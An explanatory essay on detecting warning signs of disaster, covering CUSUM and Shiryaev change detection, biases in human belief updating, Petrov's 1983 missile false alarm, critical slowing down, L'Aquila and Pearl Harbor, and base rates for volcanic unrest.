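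### Detecting that something has changed

Most warnings come as a series of observations rather than a single dramatic sign. Volcanologists, for example, get new earthquake counts every week and have to judge whether a volcano has passed from a quiet state to a restless one. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The aim is to detect the change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms.

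In a simple model, every week at a volcano is either busy or calm. If the volcano is restless, 60 per cent of weeks are busy, and if it is quiet, 20 per cent are. A busy week therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of restlessness, and a calm week has a ratio of 40 to 80, or one half. Each week, a quiet volcano has a 1 per cent chance of turning restless, after which it stays restless.

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the calculation for the probability p that the change has already happened. Each week has two steps. First, allow for the chance q that the change happened since last week:

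p′ = p + (1 − p) × q.

Then apply Bayes' rule to the new observation, whose likelihood ratio is L:

new odds = L × p′ / (1 − p′).

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev proposed raising the alarm the first time the probability that a change has already happened, given the observations so far, reaches a fixed level. If the observations are independent of one another before and after the change, and the chance of a change is the same every week, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. The right level depends on how many weeks of delay one would accept to avoid one false alarm.

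The statistician E. S. Page had proposed another method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It keeps a running score W, which starts at zero:

new W = the larger of 0 and W + ln L.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A busy week adds 1.1 to the score W and a calm week subtracts 0.7, but W never falls below zero. The alarm sounds when W reaches a chosen threshold. CUSUM doesn't require an estimate of q, which helps when nobody knows how often volcanoes become restless.

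| Week | Observation | Probability that the volcano is restless | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | busy | 3% | 1.1 |
| 2 | busy | 11% | 2.2 |
| 3 | calm | 6% | 1.5 |
| 4 | busy | 19% | 2.6 |
| 5 | busy | 42% | 3.7 |
| 6 | busy | 69% | 4.8 |

No single week in the table is alarming, since quiet volcanoes have busy weeks too, but the evidence accumulates over the weeks. An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation with a limit. Xie and colleagues explain that this discards the information in earlier observations, a loss that matters most when the change is small. However, the Shewhart chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs, so it suits sudden large failures better than slow deterioration.

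The floor at zero in CUSUM keeps a long quiet period from counting as evidence against a change that happens later, a mistake that people also make. Without the floor, a hundred calm weeks would lower the score to −69, and it would take more than sixty busy weeks to return to zero. Shiryaev's calculation avoids this mistake through q, which slightly raises the probability that the change has happened every week.

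If a restless volcano has a 2 per cent chance of erupting in the coming month and a quiet one has almost none, the 42 per cent probability in week 5 that the volcano is restless gives about a 0.8 per cent chance of eruption. That is the first week in which the risk passes the town's action threshold, although the volcano is still more likely to be quiet than restless.

### The price of fewer false alarms

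Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real change. For CUSUM, setting the level at ln 100, or 4.6, keeps false alarms to at most one every hundred weeks on average. The run in the table passes that level in week 6, but that run is unusually busy. After a real change the score rises by about 0.38 a week on average, so the typical delay is 4.6 divided by 0.38, or about twelve weeks. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about six weeks.

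Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile if there is time. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, the observations follow a bell curve whose average moves up by one standard deviation. Lowering the probability of a false alarm from 12 per cent to 0.6 per cent doubled the average delay in detecting the shift, from 7 observations to 14. Lowering it a further thousandfold, to about 6 in a million, raised the delay to only 28. The delay grows logarithmically as the false-alarm probability falls, so when each observation is informative, a few more can make a false alarm much less likely.

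Xie and colleagues show a series whose average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, too little to see by eye. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. With a level of 1, it gave a false alarm at observation 112. Sixty observations take two months at one a day, but only a second at sixty a second. This was a single run and another would give different numbers, but in general a detector's delay has to be compared with the time available to act. If a town needs a week to evacuate and restless volcanoes usually erupt within ten weeks, a detector with a typical delay of twelve weeks would usually warn too late, however rarely it gives a false alarm. The town would have to accept more false alarms or find more informative signs.

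No method is fastest for every possible time of change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he addressed this in 1971 by comparing methods on their worst case. By that standard, CUSUM is close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare, and later work showed that a slight variant is exactly the best. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of Shiryaev's rule, adds up the evidence for every possible starting week, while CUSUM uses only the most favourable one. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports an earlier finding that CUSUM is faster for changes at the very beginning and Shiryaev–Roberts is faster for changes after a long quiet period. A volcano that has been quiet for a century is closer to the second case.

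These proofs assume that the statistician knows how observations behave before and after the change. A volcano observatory has plenty of data from the quiet state but often almost none from after a change. Some researchers look instead for a general symptom, such as slower recovery from small disturbances, known as critical slowing down. The classical setting also assumes that data are independent from week to week, which isn't true of aftershocks, for example. Versions for dependent data exist, but they need a model of the dependence.

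### How people judge a change

Most officials judge their reports by feel instead of running CUSUM on them. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people do this. A computer drew ten balls, one at a time, from an urn with mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. After each ball, 40 people at the University of Chicago stated the probability that the switch had happened, and accurate answers earned them more money. They knew the chance of a switch before each draw and the mix of colours in each urn. The ratio of the two colours in an urn, called its diagnosticity, is the likelihood ratio of one ball.

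A short case shows how much these two numbers matter. Suppose the first two balls are both blue. With diagnosticity d and shift rate q, the switch may have come before the first ball, in which case both balls are evidence for it, or between the two, in which case only the second is. The odds that it has happened are

[q × d² + q × (1 − q) × d] / (1 − q)².

If d is 1.5 and q is 0.05, the odds are 0.18 to 0.90 and the probability is 0.17. If d is 9, the same two balls give a probability of 0.92 when q is 0.10 and 0.96 when q is 0.20. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, use this example but print 0.92 for a shift rate (q) of 0.20. Their general formula also appears to have a sign reversed, since as printed it treats blue balls as evidence against the blue urn. The 2005 paper codes the colours the other way round, and its formula is correct. The error doesn't affect their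 point that someone who answers 0.60 in every case overreacts badly to the weak evidence and underreacts to the strong.

People in the experiments tended to respond mainly to the signals and too little to the system that produces them, a pattern Massey and Wu call system neglect. This should make overreaction most common when signals are noisy and changes rare, and underreaction most common when signals are precise and changes frequent. The prediction is about relative reactions. In the first experiment of 2005, the median response was too weak in 11 of the 12 combinations of signal precision and frequency of change, but the shortfall tended to grow as signals became more precise and changes more frequent, which fits the hypothesis.

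Wang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, measured the neglect in 30 people who did the same task in a brain scanner. On average, the participants treated a 1 per cent shift rate as if it were 3.7 per cent and a 10 per cent rate as if it were 6.5 per cent, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. They responded to a ball with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if the ratio were 2, and to one with a ratio of 9 as if it were 3.5.

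Practice reduced system neglect only slightly when Li and colleagues tested it. The original experiment gave people little chance to practise because the urns and the shift rate changed on every trial. Li and colleagues instead gave each of 240 students just one of twelve systems for twenty trials of ten balls each, and told them after every trial when the switch had happened. The students earned 11.05 dollars on average, compared with 12.95 dollars for perfect use of Bayes' rule and 8 dollars for answering 50 per cent every time. In the last four trials, 40 of 48 comparisons between systems still went in the direction that system neglect predicts, compared with 43 of 48 over the whole experiment. Most of the improvement was in systems with precise signals.

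Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the feedback. Only in some systems did the way of reacting that would have earned the most on one trial also do well on the others. With a diagnosticity of 3 and a shift rate of 0.10, the best way of reacting to one particular trial would have led to anything from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents on the rest, so people who learned from that trial learned the wrong thing. Volcano officials may see one or two crises in a career, so they have less to learn from than the students did, and what they learn is at least as likely to mislead them.

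The reason people neglect the system is less clear. A reviewer of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, the final version of the brain-scanner study, pointed out that people might be pulling each number towards the average of all the numbers they had seen, or avoiding answers near 0 and 100 per cent. People also reason badly with probabilities stated as percentages. The researchers replied that the 2005 experiments had found the same pattern in median answers, in trials matched to have the same correct answer, and in a task where people only predicted the next ball. These checks make a pure reporting error unlikely, but they do not rule out a pull towards the average. Such a pull can be sensible outside the laboratory. The students could trust the stated shift rate completely, but a mayor told that swarms occur in exactly 4 per cent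 of quiet months has good reason to suspect that the true figure is less extreme.

### Weak signs and strong ones

Most earlier experiments on belief used fairly strong evidence and found that people react too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, included much weaker evidence. They showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks and asked which deck it came from. The mixture of suits varied, so the card ranged from almost uninformative to nearly decisive. People overreacted to cards with likelihood ratios below about 1.5 and underreacted to those above 2. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were. When they could buy cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

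Their results fit a curve. If S is the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, people behave on average as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. For the town's swarm, with a ratio of 20, the curve gives a perceived ratio of about 7.6. Starting from 1 in 1,000, that would raise the estimate to 0.8 per cent instead of the correct 2 per cent. The residents would underestimate the danger by more than half but still be right to leave, because the threshold is only 0.5 per cent. This example goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested, since everyone in it started from even odds.

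A series of weak signs would instead make people overreact. Ten independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of 2.6, but someone who updated on them one by one along the same curve would end with a ratio of about 4.4. However, when Augenblick and colleagues showed people three cards at once, people underreacted to the number of cards. This tendency might partly protect people from counting copies of one report as separate evidence, but it would also make them undervalue independent reports.

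Skilled people with money at stake show a similar pattern. Augenblick and colleagues studied more than five million sports bets and four million daily prices of stock-market options, which imply the market's probability for an outcome. Their test doesn't require knowing the right probability. If p is a forecast, p × (1 − p) measures its uncertainty. For someone who updates correctly, the squared changes in p must on average add up to the fall in that uncertainty. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak evidence about it, and too little shortly before the end.

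The same test could show that a panel of experts is reacting to noise. A forecast that starts at 10 per cent has an uncertainty of 0.09, so its squared changes should total about 0.09 by the time the matter is settled. If the forecast rises to 40 per cent and falls back to 10 twice, the total is already 0.36, and the panel is as uncertain as when it began. One such case proves little, because the equality holds only on average, but if the panel's forecasts often swing this way, that would be a reason to discount the next swing.

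None of these experiments involved a catastrophe or a shift rate as low as one in 1,000. They still suggest that people probably overreact to a run of faint signs and underreact to a single sign that is many times more common before disasters.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, as Forden, Podvig and Postol recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Relations with the United States were tense, and NATO was preparing a military exercise. An alarm went off as the satellites signalled the launch of an American missile and then of more, five in all, according to Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and he reported a false alarm.

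Petrov later attributed his decision to "a funny feeling in my gut", as quoted by RFE/RL. He also had reasons, which concerned the warning system as much as the warning itself. The system, Oko, had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). As a software engineer, he spent most of his time adjusting its programs, so he knew its faults better than most of his superiors.

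A rough calculation shows how much that knowledge mattered. Suppose that Oko would never miss an attack and that the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 1,000. That chance is surely too high, since it would mean a 30 per cent chance of war in a year of such nights. Oko had run for about 300 nights. Even if it had given no false alarms in that time, its record could not show that it gave them less often than once in 300 nights. At that rate, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 300 and raises the probability of an attack to 23 per cent. The earlier invented example required 91 per cent for a launch. Reaching that would take a ratio of about 10,000, which means one false alarm in 27 years.

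The number of missiles lowered the probability of a real attack further, because Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds. If one real attack in fifty would begin with only five visible launches, and half of all false alarms would look like that, seeing five launches divides the odds of an attack by 25 and brings the probability down to about 1 per cent. An attacker could conceivably fire a few missiles first to kill the enemy's leaders, so the small number didn't rule out an attack, but it was strong evidence of a false alarm. The five launches also weren't independent evidence of an attack, since they came through one system and one set of programs, and a single fault could produce them all.

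The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed. Ground radar offered a better check because sunlight on clouds could not cause the same false alarm. Physics Today describes the radar as more reliable than the satellites and notes that it showed nothing unusual. That became informative only once real missiles would have come into the radar's view, several minutes after launch. Until then, the radar was equally likely to show nothing with or without an attack, a likelihood ratio of 1.

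Specialists disagree about how close the world came to war that night. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Soviet forces were built largely to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. His report mattered because the leadership would otherwise have been told that five missiles were incoming, and would have had minutes to decide and little idea how often the warning system was wrong.

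## Do the signs that came before past disasters predict the next one?

The likelihood ratio of a warning sign depends partly on how often the sign appears when no catastrophe follows. Studies of past disasters usually leave this out. After a dam bursts, investigators go through its records, find the signs that came first, and advise other engineers to watch for them. The investigators learn how often these signs came before failures, but those engineers can't use that alone to judge how likely a dam is to fail once a sign appears.

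Suppose a country has inspection records for 2,000 earth dams (the numbers here are invented). Over ten years, 20 of the dams failed, and inspectors had noticed water seeping through 18 of those.

| | Failed within ten years | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seepage** | 18 | 382 | 400 |
| **No seepage** | 2 | 1,598 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Someone who studies only the failures finds seepage in 90 per cent of them, but only 18 of the 400 seeping dams failed, or 4.5 per cent. Seepage is still useful evidence, because that rate is higher than the 1 per cent for all the dams. If 1,782 of the surviving dams had seeped, seepage would have been equally common among the failures and the survivors, and it would not have helped predict failure. Someone who studied only the failures would not notice the difference, because 90 per cent of them would still have seeped.

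The second column, for dams that did not fail, is also harder to fill in. After a failure, engineers read the inspection reports and interview people who lived downstream. They rarely investigate a standing dam this thoroughly, so some of its seepage goes unrecorded.

### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Some researchers derive warning signs from theory instead of from past disasters. The best-known example is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it approaches a tipping point. A tipping point is a level of outside pressure at which a system moves abruptly to a different state, as when a clear lake that receives more and more fertiliser turns murky. Recovery slows because the forces that return the system to its usual state weaken as the pressure approaches that level, just as a marble takes longer to roll back to the bottom of a bowl if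 the bowl becomes flatter.

Let y be the system's distance from its usual state and α the rate at which it returns. For small shocks,

dy = −αy dt + σ dW,

where dW stands for random shocks and σ for their size. If someone measures y at regular intervals of length Δ, each measurement equals the previous one multiplied by φ, plus a new random shock, with

φ = e^(−αΔ).

This φ is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. If α is 1 per week, a shock halves in about five days and weekly measurements have a φ of 0.37. If α falls to 0.1, a shock takes seven weeks to halve and φ rises to 0.90. At the tipping point, α reaches 0 and φ reaches 1. The variance of y, σ²/(2α), also grows as α falls, and is ten times larger when α is 0.1 than when it is 1.

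Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list four assumptions behind the method:

1. The system tips because a slow change carries it past a point where its usual state stops being stable.
2. The random shocks are simple in form and small.
3. The measurements are accurate, frequent and numerous enough to estimate the rate of recovery.
4. The system is close enough to the tipping point for the simple equations to apply, and the pressure keeps changing slowly in the same direction.

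They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a particular system meets these conditions.

The fourth assumption matters most for predicting when a tipping point will come. Near the most commonly studied kind of tipping point, α² falls in a straight line if the pressure rises steadily. If α² has fallen from 1 to 0.8 in ten years, extending the line to zero gives a tipping point forty years from now. But Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, warn that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that the line will continue. The pressure may reverse, a different part of the system may become the slowest to recover, or the tipping point may still be too far away for the straight line to apply. They also simulated a slow system whose tipping puts pressure on a faster one. Sometimes signs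 of the second collapse appeared only when the first was already under way, so researchers could have predicted only the first in advance.

### Tipping without slowing down

A system can also tip without first becoming less stable. In noise-induced tipping, an unusually large shock, or a run of shocks in the same direction, pushes the marble over the rim even though the bowl has not flattened. Because α has not changed, φ gives no warning. Du Plessis and colleagues give the example of a glacial lake that drains after extreme rain. They write that the best anyone can do for such events is estimate how probable one is in a given period.

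Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change too fast for a system to adapt, even though it could have adapted to a slower change of the same size. Conversely, if the pressure passes the tipping point only briefly, the system may recover before it has moved far, and a warning that correctly identified the danger becomes a false alarm.

A system can approach a tipping point slowly and still not show the usual warning signs. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found fairly simple ecological models in which the most common signals did not appear before a collapse. Recovery from disturbances slows more in some combinations of variables than in others, so an ecologist who counts adult fish may miss a change that would be visible in the young ones. Choosing what to measure requires a detailed understanding of how the system collapses,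 which Boerlijst and colleagues point out people often gain only afterwards.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose one innocent person in 1,000 would match the blood found at a crime scene. In a city of a million people, about 1,000 innocent people would match. A prosecutor who tells the jury that a matching defendant has a one in 1,000 chance of being innocent has made a mistake. He has confused the chance that an innocent person matches with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Officials could have made the same mistake with the Colombian figure of 25 per cent.

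Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argued that researchers make a similar mistake when they test warning signs on historical collapses. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a minimum size. Conditions in the simulation never changed, so the population never came closer to a tipping point and could collapse only by chance. They then selected 266 runs that collapsed and looked for the usual warning signs in the data just before each collapse. They measured trends with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a series that always rises, −1 for one that always falls, and about 0 for one with no trend.

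Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise in the selected runs, even though the system was not losing stability. Someone who collected only these collapses would think the method had worked. The paper shows the whole distribution of τ but gives no single false-alarm rate. That rate would depend on how large a τ one treats as a warning. The paper also gives the total number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another, so the share that collapsed is uncertain.

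The ecologist John Drake was more hopeful, suggesting that if the signs also rise before collapses caused by chance, perhaps they can predict those too. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* with a second simulation, of a system that has only one stable state and therefore cannot tip. They selected the runs that had strayed about 3.6 standard deviations from that state and found the same rising trends. A system has to move quickly in one direction to get that far before the restoring force pulls it back, so successive measurements resemble each other and the variance grows with the distance.

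The reply is partly compatible with Drake's idea, since a system already moving quickly towards the edge is in more danger than one that isn't. But Boettiger and Hastings also show that large excursions happen quickly, even if it takes a long time for one to begin. A manager who saw the signs in time to act would have to act quickly, and the excursion might still end harmlessly.

### Tests that include the survivors

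Researchers can measure false alarms by applying the method to systems that do not collapse. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings complained that tests of warning signals rarely included error rates. In one of their simulations, under favourable assumptions, a detector that caught 90 per cent of approaching collapses also gave false alarms about half the time.

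Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, tested the indicators on systems that could not tip. They generated twelve smooth curves, such as steady, exponential and levelling-off growth or decay, and added two kinds of random noise to each. Every series had 10,000 steps, and they calculated the indicators in a moving window of 500. They counted a signal as clear if the standard deviation and the autocorrelation both rose beyond their usual fluctuations and stayed high until the end. Eleven series gave a clear signal, so the false-positive rate was 50 per cent if there were 22 series, the total given in the text, or 46 per cent if there were 24, the number listed in the tables.

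A steepening curve can produce these signals by itself. As it climbs faster, the values within each window spread further apart, and neighbouring values differ less from each other than from the rest of the window. Subtracting the trend first removed every false signal in the study. It also removed one from the record of global surface temperature. Jäger and Füllsack acknowledge that subtracting the trend might remove some true signals too, but they could not test this because their systems had no true signals. The false-signal rate of about half depends on which curves they chose to include, so it is not an estimate for lakes or fisheries.

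In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested the method on temperature data from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Bees keep their hive warm, so its temperature is a rough sign of the colony's strength. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes in 2018. Five colonies were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived.

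The researchers compared the indicators using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that an indicator gives a higher score to a randomly chosen colony that collapsed than to a randomly chosen colony that survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect indicator has an AUC of 1.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
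| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain fall in temperature did better than either sign from the theory. Yet at the alarm level the researchers thought best, it still raised an alarm at some point for all five surviving colonies. With daily averages it also missed two of the five that collapsed, and with the 20-minute data it raised an alarm for all ten hives. Ten hives are too few for a precise error rate. But the researchers chose the alarm level using these same hives, which should have made the indicator look more accurate than it is, so the false alarms are stronger evidence against it.

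The theory might still be right about the bees, since colonies in the researchers' models recover more slowly as they approach collapse. But no lasting signal appeared in a one-year record. The trends took about 1,600 days of frequent measurements to become statistically significant, and mites can destroy a colony in one or two years.

### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes often come before a large one, so anyone who looks back after a disastrous earthquake is likely to find some. But nobody can tell such a foreshock from an ordinary small earthquake until the large one happens. Statistical studies in Italy and California had found that a strong earthquake follows about 2 per cent of possible foreshocks. That is more than 100 times the ordinary risk, but about 98 in 100 alarms would still be false. Gulia and colleagues estimate that the increase in tremors at L'Aquila had raised the probability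 of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake to only one in 10,000 a day. Their estimate is for one day and one size of earthquake, so it cannot be compared directly with the 2 per cent figure.

During the swarm a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon, a radioactive gas that escapes from rock. He drove a van with loudspeakers telling people to evacuate a nearby town, according to *Keystone Cops Italy prosecutes seismologists for failure to predict deadly quake*, an article from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network. No strong earthquake struck that town, but one struck L'Aquila a week later, and some people concluded that Giuliani had been right. To judge his method, they would have needed to know how often radon rises without an earthquake following.

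On 31 March 2009 a government committee of experts met in L'Aquila and concluded that nobody could predict earthquakes in the short term. But in a television interview that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, said that there was no danger and that the tremors were a good thing because they were releasing energy. In fact, a swarm of tremors makes a large earthquake more likely. The tremors also could not have released enough energy to matter, since it takes about 32,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3.3 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3.

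Many families in L'Aquila used to leave their houses after a tremor and spend the night outdoors. Two tremors shook the city in the hours before the earthquake on 6 April, and relatives of the dead later testified that the reassurance had persuaded people to stay inside.

The swarm was weak grounds for evacuating L'Aquila, as van Stiphout and colleagues also concluded, but people in fragile stone houses had a reasonable case for their old habit of sleeping outdoors. About 70,000 people lived in the city and 309 died in the earthquake, so an average resident's chance of dying in such an earthquake was roughly 1 in 230. If a life is worth 800,000 euros, as in the Vesuvius calculation, and the chance of the earthquake was one in 10,000, a night outdoors was worth about 35 cents to the average resident and 3.50 euros to someone whose house was ten times as dangerous. At a probability of 2 per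 cent, it would be worth about 70 euros even to the average resident. Officials could have said that the danger was higher than usual but still low, and that people in weak buildings might prefer to sleep elsewhere.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015. The prosecutors argued that false reassurance had led people to stay indoors, but many people abroad thought the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which is also how the title of PNSN's article describes the case.

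After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission how officials should use such forecasts. According to *How to forecast an earthquake* in Physics World, the commission urged all countries with active faults to use short-term forecasting models for civil protection. Its full report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), recommended that governments set probability thresholds for alerts based on costs and benefits. Japan now issues earthquake advisories even when a large earthquake remains unlikely.

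### Pearl Harbor and hindsight

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the same problem in military intelligence. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she asked why the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 surprised the United States even though it was reading Japan's secret diplomatic messages. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that pointed to the attack and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. In her view, the Americans had plenty of signals but could not pick them out of the noise.

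In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack, this looked like a plan for bombing the harbour, but Japanese officials were also collecting information about ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle. An analyst who raised the alarm over every such request would have warned of attacks on several ports. The Pearl Harbor request deserved more attention than the others because it was unusually detailed, though how much more depends on how often Tokyo asked for such detail without planning an attack.

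Some of the competing evidence was also correct. On 27 November the Navy Department sent its commanders a war warning that named the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and Borneo as possible targets. Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya within hours of Pearl Harbor. The American commanders had good reason to expect a war, but much less reason to expect the first attack to be in Hawaii.

Hindsight makes such evidence look clearer than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. In a further experiment, the effect persisted even when he asked people to answer as if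 they did not know the result. An investigator who knows which harbour burned will probably overrate the evidence about that harbour, and will also search the files for more of it.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's plans is usually ambiguous, and leaders have to interpret it quickly and with strong expectations of their own. Reforms that would have prevented the last failure tend to cause other problems. If analysts always assume the worst, for instance, they will raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening. Betts also warned against judging intelligence agencies by their famous failures. When a correct warning leads a country to prepare and the enemy calls off the attack, historians may find no evidence of the success.

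That last point also weakens some of the pessimism, because a study of failures alone cannot show that failure is inevitable. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared failures with successes and found that general strategic warnings were common in both and seldom led to action. In the successes, leaders had precise warnings about a particular attack and were willing to listen.

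In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, a small island base in the Pacific. They had the base send an uncoded radio message saying it was short of fresh water. Soon afterwards, a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water, which would have been very unlikely if AF had been anywhere else. The codebreakers had created a test with a low false-alarm rate instead of waiting for another ambiguous signal, and the American fleet was ready when the Japanese arrived.

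### What a usable sign needs

A sign without a time horizon is of little use for decisions. If someone predicts that a strong earthquake will hit L'Aquila but gives no date, the prediction will eventually come true, and nobody can count it as a false alarm in the meantime. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue that a forecast must cover a fixed period. The table of dams uses ten years, so the 4.5 per cent chance that a seeping dam will fail is a little under half a per cent a year. An engineer who compares the ten-year figure with the cost of emptying the reservoir for one month overstates the danger about a hundredfold.

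The false-alarm rate has to come from cases where no disaster happened, and these should resemble the cases in which people will use the sign. Seepage occurred in 90 per cent of the dams that failed and was absent in 81 per cent of those that did not. Informedness, a common measure of predictive skill, adds these two shares and subtracts 1, which gives 0.71 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with that score, more than 95 per cent of the seeping dams survived. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a standard way to set the alarm level that treats the rates of misses and false alarms as equally important. They note that one can instead weight the errors by their consequences, which makes more sense for a dam above a city.

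Finally, someone has to say beforehand what they would do if the sign appeared. The time left after the warning must be longer than the lead time, which includes both deciding and acting. If leaders need two weeks to agree on an evacuation that takes one week, a sign that appears ten days before an eruption comes too late to evacuate, however accurate it is. It might still leave time to close a road or move a hospital.

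Specifying what action a warning sign would trigger can also show that the sign is unnecessary. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if a precaution costs nothing, people should take it without waiting for a warning. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an imperfect alarm could help beekeepers if it came a month early and allowed them to prevent a collapse. But if treating hives for mites is cheap, beekeepers can treat them all without an alarm. An alarm becomes useful when treatment is expensive enough that they want to avoid treating healthy hives. The best indicator in the study raised false alarms for all five healthy hives.

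## Which past cases give the right base rate?

A warning sign only raises or lowers the base rate, so the final estimate depends on which past cases people count. La Soufrière on Guadeloupe had five outbreaks of steam explosions between 1690 and 1956, and none brought up fresh magma. In 1976, that record alone was a reason to stay calm. But Mount Pelée on Martinique had also produced only steam explosions, in 1792 and 1851, before the disaster of 1902, so a prefect who counted it as a comparable case had reason to evacuate.

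### One case, many classes

In the second edition of *The Logic of Chance* (1876), the logician John Venn described what philosophers now call the reference class problem. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. His chance of benefiting is 10 per cent if we count Englishmen and 90 per cent if we count consumptives. Both figures can be correct, but they don't tell us how consumptive Englishmen fare, because there may be too few of them to affect either total.

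The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That would settle Smith's case if someone had counted consumptive Englishmen. But each added detail leaves fewer cases, and a full description of John Smith fits only him. He has not yet been to Madeira, so there is no outcome to count. Someone has to decide when a class is too small to be reliable. Two equally narrow classes can also overlap and have different rates, as Englishmen and consumptives do.

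Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who defines probability as a degree of belief, for example, still needs a reason to believe 10 per cent rather than 90. Hájek's answer is to treat all probabilities as conditional. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he is consumptive are then different quantities that don't contradict each other, but he still has to decide which one to act on.

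*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. A hospital can compare its predictions with outcomes for thousands of patients and learn which details make the predictions more accurate. An observatory monitoring one restless volcano has to look elsewhere for comparisons.

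### How often does unrest end in an eruption?

The obvious comparison for a restless volcano is other restless volcanoes. Volcanologists have counted these several times, with different results.

Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, studied official alerts for 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. No eruption followed in 33 per cent of the alerts, and in another 43 per cent officials raised the level only after the eruption had begun. If we leave out those late alerts, an eruption followed about 42 per cent of the rest. Even this figure is probably too high, because the study excluded volcanoes that had not erupted since alert systems came into use, however long they had been restless. Winson and colleagues also could not count unrest for which nobody issued an alert.

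Most of these eruptions were small. Only 40 of the 194 in the study reached 3 or more on the volcanic explosivity index, a scale of eruption size that runs from 0 to 8. Officials had raised the alert before 12 of those, or about 30 per cent. They had issued roughly 100 alerts in advance, so about one in eight alerts preceded an eruption of that size. Tomblin's figure for La Soufrière was also one in eight, but it was for a single volcano and a more dangerous kind of eruption.

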